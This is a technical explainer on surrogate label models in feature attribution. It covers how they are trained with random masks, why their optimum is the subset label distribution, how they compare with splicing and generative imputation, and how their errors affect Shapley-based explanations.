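# Surrogate label models and how their errors affect explanations of predictions

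## The label distribution behind an explanation, and why it must be estimated

A classifier takes a set of measurements, called features, and returns a probability for each possible label. A hospital might use one to estimate the probability of pneumonia from a patient's age, blood tests and chest scan. Modern classifiers have so many parameters that nobody can find the reason for a prediction by inspecting them. Feature attribution, a branch of machine learning, tries to explain a prediction afterwards by working out which features it depended on.

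Many of these methods remove features and observe how the prediction changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 25 existing methods that do this, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarize the measurements for a reader.

Removing features is difficult because most classifiers need a value for every feature, whereas a doctor can guess at pneumonia without the scan. A removal method needs the probability of the label given only some of the features, which is unknown. Researchers therefore train another model, the surrogate label model, to estimate it, and errors in the estimate affect every explanation built on it.

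### Features, labels and masks

Each input has $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and a label $y$ that takes one of $K$ values. Pairs of inputs and labels are drawn from a real-world distribution $F$. The true label distribution $F(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each label when all the features are known. The label can still be uncertain, since two patients with identical records can have different illnesses. In that case, even a perfect predictor would assign every illness a probability below 1.

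Now let $S$ be a subset of the features and $x_S$ their values. The subset label distribution $F(y \mid x_S)$ gives the probability of each label when only the features in $S$ are known. It follows from the true label distribution by averaging over the features outside $S$, written $\bar S$:

$$F(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} F(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, F(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S}).$$

In words: fill in the hidden features in every possible way, and weight each filling by how often it accompanies the values on show.

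An invented example with two features makes this concrete.

| Fever | Cough | Share of patients | Probability of flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40% | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 10% | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 10% | 0.3 |
| no | no | 40% | 0.1 |

For a patient with both symptoms, the probability of flu is 0.9 when both are known. If only the fever is known, we average over whether the patient coughs. Since 80% of feverish patients cough, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Knowing only the cough gives 0.78 by the same arithmetic, and knowing neither symptom gives 0.48.

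A mask $s$ is a string of $d$ zeros and ones that marks each feature as shown (1) or hidden (0). A masking function $m(x, s)$ keeps the shown values of $x$ and replaces the rest with a placeholder. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses a placeholder outside the range of every feature. Zero would be a poor choice for many measurements because a hidden value would look the same as a real reading of zero.

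Some explanation methods give every feature an attribution score, a number measuring how much the feature contributed to the prediction. Others return only a subset of features. The rule or trained model that picks the subset is called a selector. Scores are easy to convert into subsets. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) keeps the top $n$ percent of features by score.

A natural target for a selector, stated formally in the 2021 paper by Jethani and colleagues, is the smallest subset for which $F(y \mid x_S) = F(y \mid x)$, so that hiding the rest of the input does not change the label distribution. In the flu example, neither symptom alone meets this standard, since 0.82 and 0.78 are both below 0.9. Checking whether a subset meets it requires the subset label distribution, and because a selector may return any subset, that distribution is needed for all of them.

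### The quantities used to compare them

Suppose a model assigns probabilities $q(y)$ to the labels, and the label then turns out to be $y$. The log-likelihood of that label is

$$\log q(y).$$

The log probability of the observed label is close to zero when the model gave that label a high probability and strongly negative when the model gave it a low one. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives about −0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about −2.30.

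The entropy of a distribution $p$ measures how uncertain the label is, even for someone who has exactly the right probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y).$$

For the flu patient, entropy falls from 0.69 with no symptoms known to 0.33 with both.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the price of using probabilities $q$ when the right ones are $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

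The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping $p$ and $q$ changes it. It is 0.025 if we keep only the fever instead of both symptoms, and 0.050 if we keep only the cough, so by this measure the fever is the better one-symptom explanation.

If labels follow $p$, the average log-likelihood under $q$ equals $-H(p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. A model can thus score badly because the label is hard to predict or because its probabilities are wrong, and the average score alone does not distinguish these causes.

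The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. Here the features are the players, and a value function $v(S)$ assigns a number to each subset of them, such as the probability of a chosen label given $x_S$. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr].$$

In this formula, if the features are revealed one at a time in random order, the score of feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ when that feature is revealed.

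*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) lists four axioms that this formula satisfies. The scores add up to the difference between the value function with all features known and with none known. Features that always make the same difference get the same score, and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. The scores for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of each function's scores. Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four axioms.

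For the flu patient, the fever raises the probability by 0.34 if we add it first and by 0.12 if we add it second, so its score is the average, 0.23. The cough's score is 0.19, and the two scores add up to the 0.42 increase from 0.48 to 0.90. An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ subsets, and each value is the probability of the label given only the features in $S$. Any error in these values carries over to the scores.

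### Why the data do not settle it

With two binary features there are nine combinations, since each feature can be "yes", "no" or hidden. A few hundred patient records would be enough to estimate all nine probabilities reasonably well. With 20 binary features there are $3^{20}$ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, each with its own label distribution.

No dataset covers that many cases. Counting labels works when few features are shown. Two binary features split 10,000 records into four groups, which are usually large enough to count labels in. With all 20 shown, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so the same 10,000 records leave at least 99% of them without an example. Real-valued features make examples even scarcer, because two patients almost never have exactly the same blood test results. The shortage is partly offset because all these distributions derive from one underlying $F$, so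 a model that learns one of them can learn something about similar ones.

*Learning about an exponential amount of conditional distributions* (2019) also arrives at a number of order $3^d$, but it counts prediction problems among the features themselves, before any values are filled in. Each feature is either given, a target to predict, or unobserved. The 3.5 billion above is instead the number of combinations of particular values for the shown features, with the label as the only target.

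Brute force works for small problems. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) used survey data with ten yes-or-no questions about drug use to predict whether the respondent had ever taken LSD. With so few binary features, they could look up the records that matched any partial set of answers. They also fitted a separate random forest to each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets of features, and the resulting scores agreed with those from the lookup. With twenty features, this would take more than a million forests.

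Faster fitting raises this limit but does not remove it. Olsen and Christensen report that, in an earlier comparison, fitting a separate model for each subset was quite consistently the most accurate way to estimate conditional values for Shapley scores, ahead of one shared model for all subsets. However, training that many models took too long to use deep networks. TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, makes predictions for a new table without retraining, and it gave the best results in most of the tests Olsen and Christensen ran. But those tests used datasets small enough to go through every subset; their simulation had eight features and so 256 subsets. The reason to use one shared model is therefore probably that larger datasets have too many subsets to handle separately, and the shared model may be less accurate.

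### Why the original model cannot fill the gap

An obvious shortcut is to blank out the hidden features, run the original model, whose predictions need explaining, on what remains, and use the label probabilities it returns.

A classifier can make biased predictions when parts of an input are hidden, because its training included no such inputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives a medical example. An image classifier correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, and still finds it when only part of the relevant region is visible. But when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the image, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, the errors tend towards "healthy", even when the patches avoid the central area where tumours are most likely.

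Sridhar and colleagues measure this bias as the KL divergence between how often the model predicts each class on blanked inputs and how often it does so on complete ones. This measure slightly overstates the bias. When every feature is hidden, the right prediction is the most common class for every input, so even a perfect subset label distribution would produce some shift in the predicted classes. But this does little to justify a shift when a tumour is still visible.

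As a remedy, they fit a linear correction to the frozen model's outputs, which takes surprisingly little compute and which they find competitive with full retraining on several medical benchmarks. This suggests that much of the distortion is a uniform skew. Still, a correction that uses only the outputs cannot distinguish two blanked inputs for which the model returns the same numbers, even if their visible features support different labels.

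Splicing avoids blanks. It fills the hidden slots with values from another record drawn at random, and the value function becomes the average prediction over many such composites. For a model output $f$, Frye and colleagues contrast it with the version that respects the links between features:

$$v_{\text{spliced}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x' \mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x')\bigr].$$

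When $f$ matches the true label distribution, the conditional version equals $F(y \mid x_S)$ exactly, but the spliced version generally does not. Half of all patients in the flu example cough, so splicing a random cough status onto a feverish patient gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, while the correct value is 0.82. The predictor in this example is perfect for every combination of symptoms, so the error comes entirely from pairing a fever with no cough more often than the two occur together in real patients. A real model adds further error whenever the spliced input is unlike anything in its training data.

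How much damage this does is hard to judge on real data, where nobody knows the right explanation, so Frye and colleagues built a problem where it is known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 real-valued features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden binary value. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. These points are outliers because their first five features disagree with the other fifteen.

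An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector built from random trees, separated the two kinds of point with 100% accuracy at every noise level tested. Frye and colleagues then computed Shapley values for its outputs and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features, which made the outliers unusual, received the five largest scores. With spliced inputs, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. In one example, feature 7 scored higher than three of the first five features, although its value was not unusual. Drawing the hidden features conditionally produced far fewer errors at every noise level.

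Suppose a point's readings all centre on 1, and we hide some of its features and fill them in from a random record. About half the time, that record's readings centre on 0, so the composite contains features that disagree, as an outlier does. The detector flags these composites, and the Shapley calculation then credits features that had no part in the original prediction.

The experiment's design favours conditional draws in two ways. Frye and colleagues wrote the data-generating process themselves, so they could sample the hidden features from the exact conditional distribution, which nobody can do with hospital records. They also set a strict test, counting an explanation as wrong if even one feature was misplaced. The experiment is good evidence against splicing, but it does not show how well an estimated distribution would do in place of the exact one.

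Splicing also makes it possible to hide a model's dependence on a feature. On US census data, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income and then fine-tuned it to reduce its dependence on sex. The two models made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, yet the spliced Shapley value for sex dropped to zero after fine-tuning, while the conditional values stayed similar. A model's behavior on real inputs barely constrains its behavior on unreal ones, so someone who wants a favorable explanation can change the model's outputs on unreal inputs with little effect on its real predictions.

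### Is it the model's behaviour all the same?

A serious reply is that if blanking a feature changes the model's output, an explanation ought to report that change because it is part of the model's behavior. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject the usual argument against blanks on these grounds. Hooker and colleagues had argued that blanked inputs lie outside the training distribution, so nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was removed or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues answer that there is no ambiguity for one particular trained model, since the features changed and the prediction changed with them, and that asking what would have happened had the input been familiar means asking about a different model.

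Hase and colleagues argue that someone who reads that a word was important expects to learn how training led the model to treat that word as evidence. But on inputs unlike any in training, the output depends heavily on things the training data didn't affect, such as the random starting weights and the designer's settings. Hase and colleagues call the resulting explanations "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

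Their extreme example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Each judgement is explained by replacing the word with a mask token, so the comparison is always with a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in training. Every importance score therefore depends on an output that the model had no data to learn.

The argument seems right, but it depends on what readers expect, and a developer who wants to know how a deployed model handles blank fields may expect something else. The argument also has measurable consequences. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two text datasets. They deleted 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and compared five ways of representing the deletion. They deleted the same words each time, so differences in accuracy must come from the representation. On one dataset,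 replacing words with zeros made BERT up to 10.45 points less accurate than replacing them with a mask token.

Surprisingly, averaging over plausible words from a generative model regularly trailed the best method by more than ten points, even though it was the closest of the five to a conditional draw. Conditional filling therefore does not guarantee good behaviour when the generator is estimated.

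Adding masked copies of the inputs to the training data raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the five representations. This part of the study excluded the computationally intensive averaging method. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. A model can evidently learn to handle missing features if its training data includes masked inputs.

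Drawing hidden features conditionally requires their distribution given the shown ones, which is as hard to obtain from finite data as the label distribution given a subset of features. One can train a generator for the missing features, or train a surrogate label model that takes masked inputs and outputs label probabilities directly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that both approaches add a model whose own validity someone has to verify.

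### Two things called a surrogate

"Surrogate" also has an older meaning in interpretability that is easy to confuse with this one. In that sense, a surrogate is a simple, readable model, typically linear or a small tree, that imitates a complicated one. LIME, the standard example, samples variations of one input, records the original model's predicted probabilities for them, and fits a linear model to those probabilities. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

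Some methods for estimating Shapley values use a similar idea. *ShapleyOG* (2026) describes estimators that evaluate $v$ on a limited number of subsets, fit a linear model, a set of trees or a Gaussian process to the results, and compute the Shapley values of the fitted function in place of those of $v$.

A surrogate label model returns label probabilities for an input under any mask. It is usually a neural network about as opaque as the original model, and people don't interpret its coefficients. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a network to output Shapley values in one pass. Its default value function comes from a surrogate that is separate from the original model. Olsen and Christensen also use "surrogate" for a single model shared across all subsets, though they concede that "amortized regression" might be more accurate. Below, "surrogate" alone always means the surrogate label model, $p_{\text{surr}}$.

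Both kinds can occur in one calculation. An analyst might use a surrogate label model to obtain $v(S)$ for a few thousand subsets, then fit a linear model to those values to get the scores. If the surrogate's label probabilities are wrong, the scores can be wrong even when the linear model fits the values almost perfectly.

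## How a surrogate label model is trained

A surrogate label model learns from the same labelled records as an ordinary classifier, but the training procedure hides a random set of features each time a record comes up. In 2021 Jethani and colleagues published one version under the name EVAL-X, which they meant as a check on explanations produced by other methods. A single training step goes like this:

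1. Draw a labelled example $(x, y)$ from the training data.
2. Draw a mask $s$ without looking at the example. EVAL-X tosses a fair coin for each feature.
3. Replace every hidden feature with the mask token, a placeholder that no real value can equal.
4. Run the model on the result, look up the probability it gives to the label $y$, and adjust the model's weights so that the logarithm of this probability rises.

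In practice each adjustment averages over a batch of examples, and training continues until the weights settle. A record gets a new mask every time it comes up, so the same patient appears with many different gaps. Over the whole of training, the procedure maximises

$$J(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p(s)}\bigl[\log p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid m(x,s);\beta)\bigr],$$

where $\beta$ stands for the weights and $p(s)$ for the distribution of masks. With fair coins, each of the $2^d$ masks has probability $2^{-d}$.

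This formula does not contain the subset label distribution $F(y \mid x_S)$. Each training example gives the model an incomplete record and a single label rather than a probability, so it isn't obvious that the model should learn the right probabilities.

### A worked example

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 if both bits are 1, and with probability 0.5 otherwise.

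If there are 16,000 training examples, each with its own random mask, each of the four masks comes up about 4,000 times. Under the mask that shows $x_1$ and hides $x_2$, about 2,000 examples have $x_1 = 1$, and the model receives the same input for all of them, a 1 followed by the mask token. The hidden bit is 1 in about 1,000 of these examples, of which 900 have label 1. It is 0 in the other 1,000, of which 500 have label 1.

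The model can give only one answer $q$ for all 2,000, and its total log-likelihood is

$$1400 \log q + 600 \log(1 - q).$$

The derivative, $1400/q - 600/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.7$. An answer of 0.9 would be exactly right for half of these records, but its average log-likelihood per record is −0.76, compared with −0.61 for 0.7, because it gives a probability of only 0.1 to each of the 600 labels that are 0.

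With both bits hidden, all 4,000 inputs look alike. The number with label 1 is 900 + 500 + 500 + 500 = 2,400, so the best answer is 0.6. The full set of answers is:

| | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2$ hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ hidden | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

These are the subset label probabilities, the same probabilities obtained by averaging over the hidden bits with the correct weights. Training does not require estimating those weights, because each hidden value already appears in the records with the correct frequency.

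### Why the optimum is the subset label distribution

The general argument has three steps. First, since the mask is independent of the example, the objective splits into one ordinary prediction problem per mask:

$$J(\beta) = \sum_s p(s)\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\bigl[\log p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid m(x,s);\beta)\bigr].$$

Second, fix one mask, which shows the subset $S$. The masked input contains the values $x_S$ and the positions of the placeholders, and nothing else. Group the records that share the same $x_S$. Within a group the labels follow $F(y \mid x_S)$, and the average log-likelihood is minus the entropy of that distribution minus the KL divergence from it to the model's answer. So

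$$J(\beta) = -\sum_s p(s)\;\mathbb{E}_{x_S}\Bigl[H\bigl(F(y \mid x_S)\bigr) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(F(y \mid x_S)\,\|\,p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid m(x,s);\beta)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Third, the entropy does not depend on the weights, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The objective is therefore largest when

$$p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid m(x,s)) = F(y \mid x_S)$$

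for every mask with non-zero probability and every $x_S$ that occurs in the data. A mask with probability zero drops out of the sum. If training never hid both bits in the example, the model's answer for that case could be anything.

The first step fails if the mask depends on the input. Suppose a procedure always shows $x_1$ but hides $x_2$ only when it is 0. Then every record that produces the input "1, hidden" has $x_2 = 0$, so the best prediction is 0.5 instead of 0.7. In general, when the mask depends on the input, the optimum is the label distribution given both the shown values and the mask, $F(y \mid x_S, s)$. Covert and colleagues point out that L2X and INVASE, two explanation methods that train the predictor jointly with a selector, have this problem because the selector uses the input to choose the mask.

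The third step assumes a flexible model, because one set of weights has to bring every divergence to zero at once, for all masks and all values. The proof in Jethani and colleagues (2021) avoids this requirement by treating the model as a collection of functions, one per subset, each with its own parameters, and using the mask to select the function. A real network shares its weights across subsets, and a simple model can fail even with two bits. For example, a logistic regression might compute its log-odds as the sum of one term for the state of $x_1$ and one for the state of $x_2$, where each state is 1, 0 or hidden. If three of the four complete inputs get a probability of 0.5, their log-odds are zero, so the log-odds of the fourth must also be zero. This model can't return 0.9 when both bits are 1 and 0.5 for the other three complete inputs, however much data it has.

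The proof also uses expectations over the true distribution $F$, whereas training uses a finite sample. If only twenty records match the input "1, hidden", fifteen of them might have label 1, and the best prediction on that sample would be 0.75.

### What goes in the gaps

The second step fails if the placeholder also occurs as a real measurement, because the model's best prediction then blends the cases where the value is missing with those where it was actually measured. Covert and colleagues suggest either choosing a placeholder that never occurs in the data or giving the model the mask as an additional input. For their surrogate on census records, they did both, filling gaps with −1 and appending the mask, and found that appending the mask improved the surrogate's match with the original model. On gene-expression data, they filled gaps with each gene's average, which would be a poor choice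 on its own but is harmless when the model also receives the mask.

The theory in the 2023 paper by Jethani and colleagues requires hidden parts of the input to be replaced with a placeholder outside the range of the data. In the experiments, however, the surrogates for images and heart recordings used zeros, and only the text surrogate used a dedicated mask token. The harm is probably limited, because the hidden blocks were 32 by 32 pixels or 0.08 seconds of signal, and a real block of only zeros should be rarer than a single zero. But the proof does not apply where the data do contain such blocks.

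### The objective as a divergence

The 2023 paper writes the objective as a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{F(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(s)}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(F(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid m(x,s);\beta)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This looks like a different goal, because it compares the surrogate with the label distribution given all the features. Expanding the divergence for one input gives

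$$-H\bigl(F(y \mid x)\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim F(y \mid x)}\bigl[\log p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid m(x,s);\beta)\bigr],$$

and the first term does not depend on the weights. Minimising $\mathcal{L}$ is thus the same as maximising $J$. Nobody knows $F(y \mid x)$, but each observed label is a draw from it, which is all that the log-likelihood form requires.

Even a perfect surrogate doesn't bring the divergence form of the loss to zero. For the input "1, hidden", the correct output of 0.7 has a divergence of 0.116 from the complete-input probability of 0.9 and 0.087 from that of 0.5, so the loss cannot go below the average of the two divergences, 0.102. This minimum is the information lost by hiding $x_2$, not surrogate error.

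Any mask distribution that gives every subset a nonzero probability has the same optimum, but the choice of distribution matters when data and capacity are limited. Covert and colleagues prefer to draw the number of shown features uniformly from 0 to $d$, then draw a random subset of that size.

### Other ways to estimate the same probabilities

The most direct alternative is to train a separate model for each subset of features. Each model is an ordinary classifier that needs no masks or placeholders. Because it fits only one label distribution, a difficult subset cannot worsen the fit for an easy one. The obstacle is again the number of models. Jethani and colleagues (2023) divide each retinal photograph into 289 blocks, which would require about $10^{87}$ models.

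With eleven features, there are 2,048 separate models, and in 2021 Jethani and colleagues trained them all on each of three synthetic datasets to check EVAL-X. They took the features chosen by four explanation methods and measured how well EVAL-X and the matching separate models predicted the labels from them. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. AUROC was lower with EVAL-X in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.027. Jethani and colleagues call the difference small and say that the trend among the methods is preserved. That is mostly fair, but L2X and INVASE swapped ranks on the first dataset, where the gaps were largest. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so the check provides little evidence about whether the probabilities are right.

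For small tables, separate models can take less computing time than a single surrogate. *Supplement to A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Model-Agnostic Shapley Value*, by Olsen, Glad and colleagues, reports computing times for simulated data with 1,000 training records and eight features. Separate generalised additive models, which add up one smooth curve per feature, took 44 seconds for all the subsets together. A large neural surrogate took almost 14 hours, or 44 minutes when training was stopped once it no longer helped. Simple regression surrogates with interaction terms took seconds and were often more accurate than the large networks, though a large network with long training was the best surrogate in the most complex setting.

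A developer who has not yet built the predictor can train it with masks from the start, so that it serves as its own surrogate. There is then only one model to train, and no second model that might disagree with it. The objective is still $J$, and the masks must still be independent. However, the network has to perform well on both complete and incomplete inputs, and the capacity it uses for incomplete inputs may reduce its accuracy on complete ones. Olsen and colleagues left this approach out of their main comparison because it can't explain a model that already exists, and most predictive models do not accept missing features.

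For an existing model, one can fit the surrogate to the model's outputs instead of the labels. Frye and colleagues do this with squared error. If $f_y(x)$ is the original model's probability for class $y$ and $g_y(x_S)$ is the surrogate's, they minimise the average of

$$\bigl(f_y(x) - g_y(x_S)\bigr)^2$$

over records, classes and subsets, drawing the subsets with the weights from the Shapley formula. The best single guess under squared error is the mean, so the optimum is the average output of the original model over all the ways to complete $x_S$. Covert and colleagues use cross-entropy for classifiers, which equals the KL divergence from the original model's output plus a term that the surrogate can't affect. It has the same optimum, by the same proof as above with $f$ in place of $F$.

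Squared error and KL divergence penalize an imperfect surrogate differently. Suppose the surrogate returns 0.41 where the right answer is 0.5, and 0.01 where the right answer is 0.1. Squared error penalizes both mistakes equally because each is off by 0.09. KL divergence penalizes the second almost nine times as heavily, 0.144 against 0.016. A surrogate trained with KL therefore tends to use more of its capacity to avoid overconfident answers, which matters if the explanation method later takes logarithms of those answers.

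Training a surrogate on the original model's outputs provides probabilities as targets instead of single noisy labels, and it works on records that have no label. However, each model that needs explaining requires its own surrogate. A surrogate trained this way approximates the original model, including its mistakes, while one trained on labels approximates the data.

The last alternative is a generative model that fills in the hidden features. Frye and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few variables and reconstructs the record from them. They add a second encoder, which takes a record with some features hidden and predicts the compressed version of the full record. To estimate a value, they draw a compressed version from the second encoder, decode it into a complete record, run the original model on that record, and average the outputs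 over many draws.

A generator has to model much more than a surrogate does. Given half of a chest scan, a surrogate only has to estimate the probability of pneumonia, while a generator has to produce the other half of the image. The generator approach also depends on the original model giving sensible predictions for the generated records. Its advantage is that one generator can be reused for every model trained on the same data.

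Frye and colleagues compared the two methods on four datasets. The table gives the mean squared difference between the original model's output on a complete record and each method's estimate from part of that record. No method can reach zero, because part of a record does not determine the output. Only the drug-use data were simple enough for the lowest achievable value to be computed.

| Dataset | Splicing in random records | Generative model | Surrogate | Best achievable |
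|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone age | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

On the drug-use data, the surrogate's error is 0.0005 above the best achievable value, and the generator's is 0.0100 above it. The surrogate's results also varied less over ten repeated trainings, and it needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations to reach the same precision. The comparison somewhat favours the surrogate, because it is trained to minimise exactly the quantity in the table and the generator is not.

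In simulations by Olsen and colleagues, by contrast, a generative method was usually the most accurate choice apart from methods that assumed a particular family of distributions for the data. Separate regressions were often more accurate than the generative method when the features did not interact. One likely reason for the different result is that 1,000 training records are few for a large neural surrogate. The test also differed, because Olsen and colleagues scored the final Shapley values against the true ones and their models predicted a number instead of a class. The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of surrogates and generative methods.

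The generative method took about 40 minutes in those simulations. A variant took 5 minutes but was consistently less accurate. It generated the original model's output along with the features, so it never had to run the model on the completed records. Most of the generative method's time evidently goes to running the original model thousands of times rather than to training the generator.

### Explanation methods that use a surrogate

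Five methods depend on a surrogate label model to produce explanations. EVAL-X is not one of them because it only evaluates existing explanations.

| Method | Quantity computed from the surrogate | Where the explanation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | Log-probability of the label given the selected features | A trained selector |
| SHAP-S | Probability of a chosen class | A separate calculation for each input |
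| FastSHAP | Probability of a chosen class | A network trained to output the scores |
| SHAP-KL | Divergence from the full-input distribution | A separate calculation for each input |
| FastSHAP-KL | Divergence from the full-input distribution | A network trained to output the scores |

REAL-X, from the 2021 paper by Jethani and colleagues, trains a selector $q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x)$ that gives each feature a probability of being shown. The selector maximises

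$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x)}\bigl[\log p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda\,|S|\bigr],$$

so it gains from features that help the surrogate predict the label and pays a price $\lambda$ for each one it shows. The surrogate's own updates use only random masks, never the selector's, which keeps the independence that the proof requires. Training the surrogate to completion first, or updating both side by side, gave similar results on the three synthetic datasets.

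The other four methods estimate Shapley values. SHAP-S is the SHAP method with one replacement: the value of a subset is $p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid m(x,s))$ instead of the original model's output on an input with filled gaps. It samples a few hundred to a few thousand subsets of one input and looks for scores $\phi$ such that the scores of the shown features add up, as nearly as possible, to the change in value from the fully hidden input:

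$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{p(s)}\Bigl[\bigl(v(s) - v(\mathbf{0}) - s^\top\phi\bigr)^2\Bigr], \qquad p(s) \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

These weights favour very small and very large subsets. If the fit uses all subsets and the scores must add up exactly for the complete input, the solution is the Shapley values. In the two-bit example, for an input of two ones and the label 1, the value is 0.6 with neither bit shown, 0.7 with either bit alone and 0.9 with both, so each bit scores 0.15.

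SHAP-KL, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the calculation and changes the value function to

$$v_x(s) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid m(x,s))\bigr).$$

SHAP-KL gives a subset a high value if the surrogate's whole label distribution for that subset is close to its distribution for the complete input. It produces one set of scores per input, while SHAP-S produces one set per class. For the two bits equal to 1, the value rises from −0.226 with nothing shown to −0.116 with one bit and 0 with both, so each bit gets a score of 0.113. The surrogate supplies both distributions in the divergence, so SHAP-KL depends on its prediction for the complete input as well as its predictions for the masked inputs.

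FastSHAP and FastSHAP-KL use the same two value functions. Their trained networks save a lot of time when there are many inputs to explain. On one graphics card, Jethani and colleagues (2023) needed 22 hours to train the surrogate for retinal photographs. SHAP-S then took almost five days to explain 2,500 of them. FastSHAP took 60 hours to train and then explained the same photographs in 40 seconds.

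## Approximating the data or approximating the model

A surrogate trained on labels and a surrogate trained on the original model's outputs estimate different probabilities, so an estimate that is exactly right for one can be wrong for the other. Measuring a surrogate's error therefore requires specifying which probability it should estimate.

One possible target is the subset label distribution $F(y \mid x_S)$, which describes the data and would be the same if nobody had ever built a predictor. The other target describes the original model. If $f_y(x)$ is the probability that this model gives to label $y$ on a complete input, its conditional average is

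$$\bar f_y(x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} F(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, f_y(x_S, x_{\bar S}).$$

Both targets are averages over possible values of the hidden features, weighted by their frequencies in real data. The target for approximating the data averages the true label probabilities, and the target for approximating the model averages the model's outputs.

### Two surrogates without error

In the earlier example with two independent bits, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 if both bits are 1 and 0.5 otherwise. Suppose the model to be explained ignores $x_2$ and outputs 0.7 when $x_1 = 1$ and 0.5 when $x_1 = 0$. It is a respectable model, since exactly 70% of the inputs that get an output of 0.7 have label 1. Now train one surrogate perfectly on the labels and another perfectly on this model's outputs, and explain the input with both bits equal to 1:

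| | Trained on labels | Trained on the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing shown | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only $x_1$ shown | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only $x_2$ shown | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Both shown | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0.15 | 0 |

Neither surrogate has any estimation error. The label-trained one measures how much each bit reveals about the label, and the other measures how much it reveals about this model's prediction. An analyst who presented the scores of 0.15 as an explanation of the model would be explaining a prediction of 0.9 that the model never made. The mistake is detectable because the label-trained scores add up to 0.30, but the model's prediction is only 0.10 above its average.

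Using the wrong target also distorts the measured error. On the complete input, the KL divergence from the true label distribution to the surrogate trained on the model's outputs is 0.116. More data or longer training would not reduce it, because the surrogate already reproduces the model exactly.

### When the targets coincide

Frye and colleagues show that the distinction disappears for a perfect model. If $f_y(x) = F(y \mid x)$ for every input that occurs, then

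$$\bar f_y(x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} F(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, F(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S}) = F(y \mid x_S).$$

The first step replaces the model's outputs with the true probabilities, and the second applies the ordinary rule for averaging over unknown features. Frye and colleagues call this the optimal-model limit and expect a flexible model trained on abundant data to approach it.

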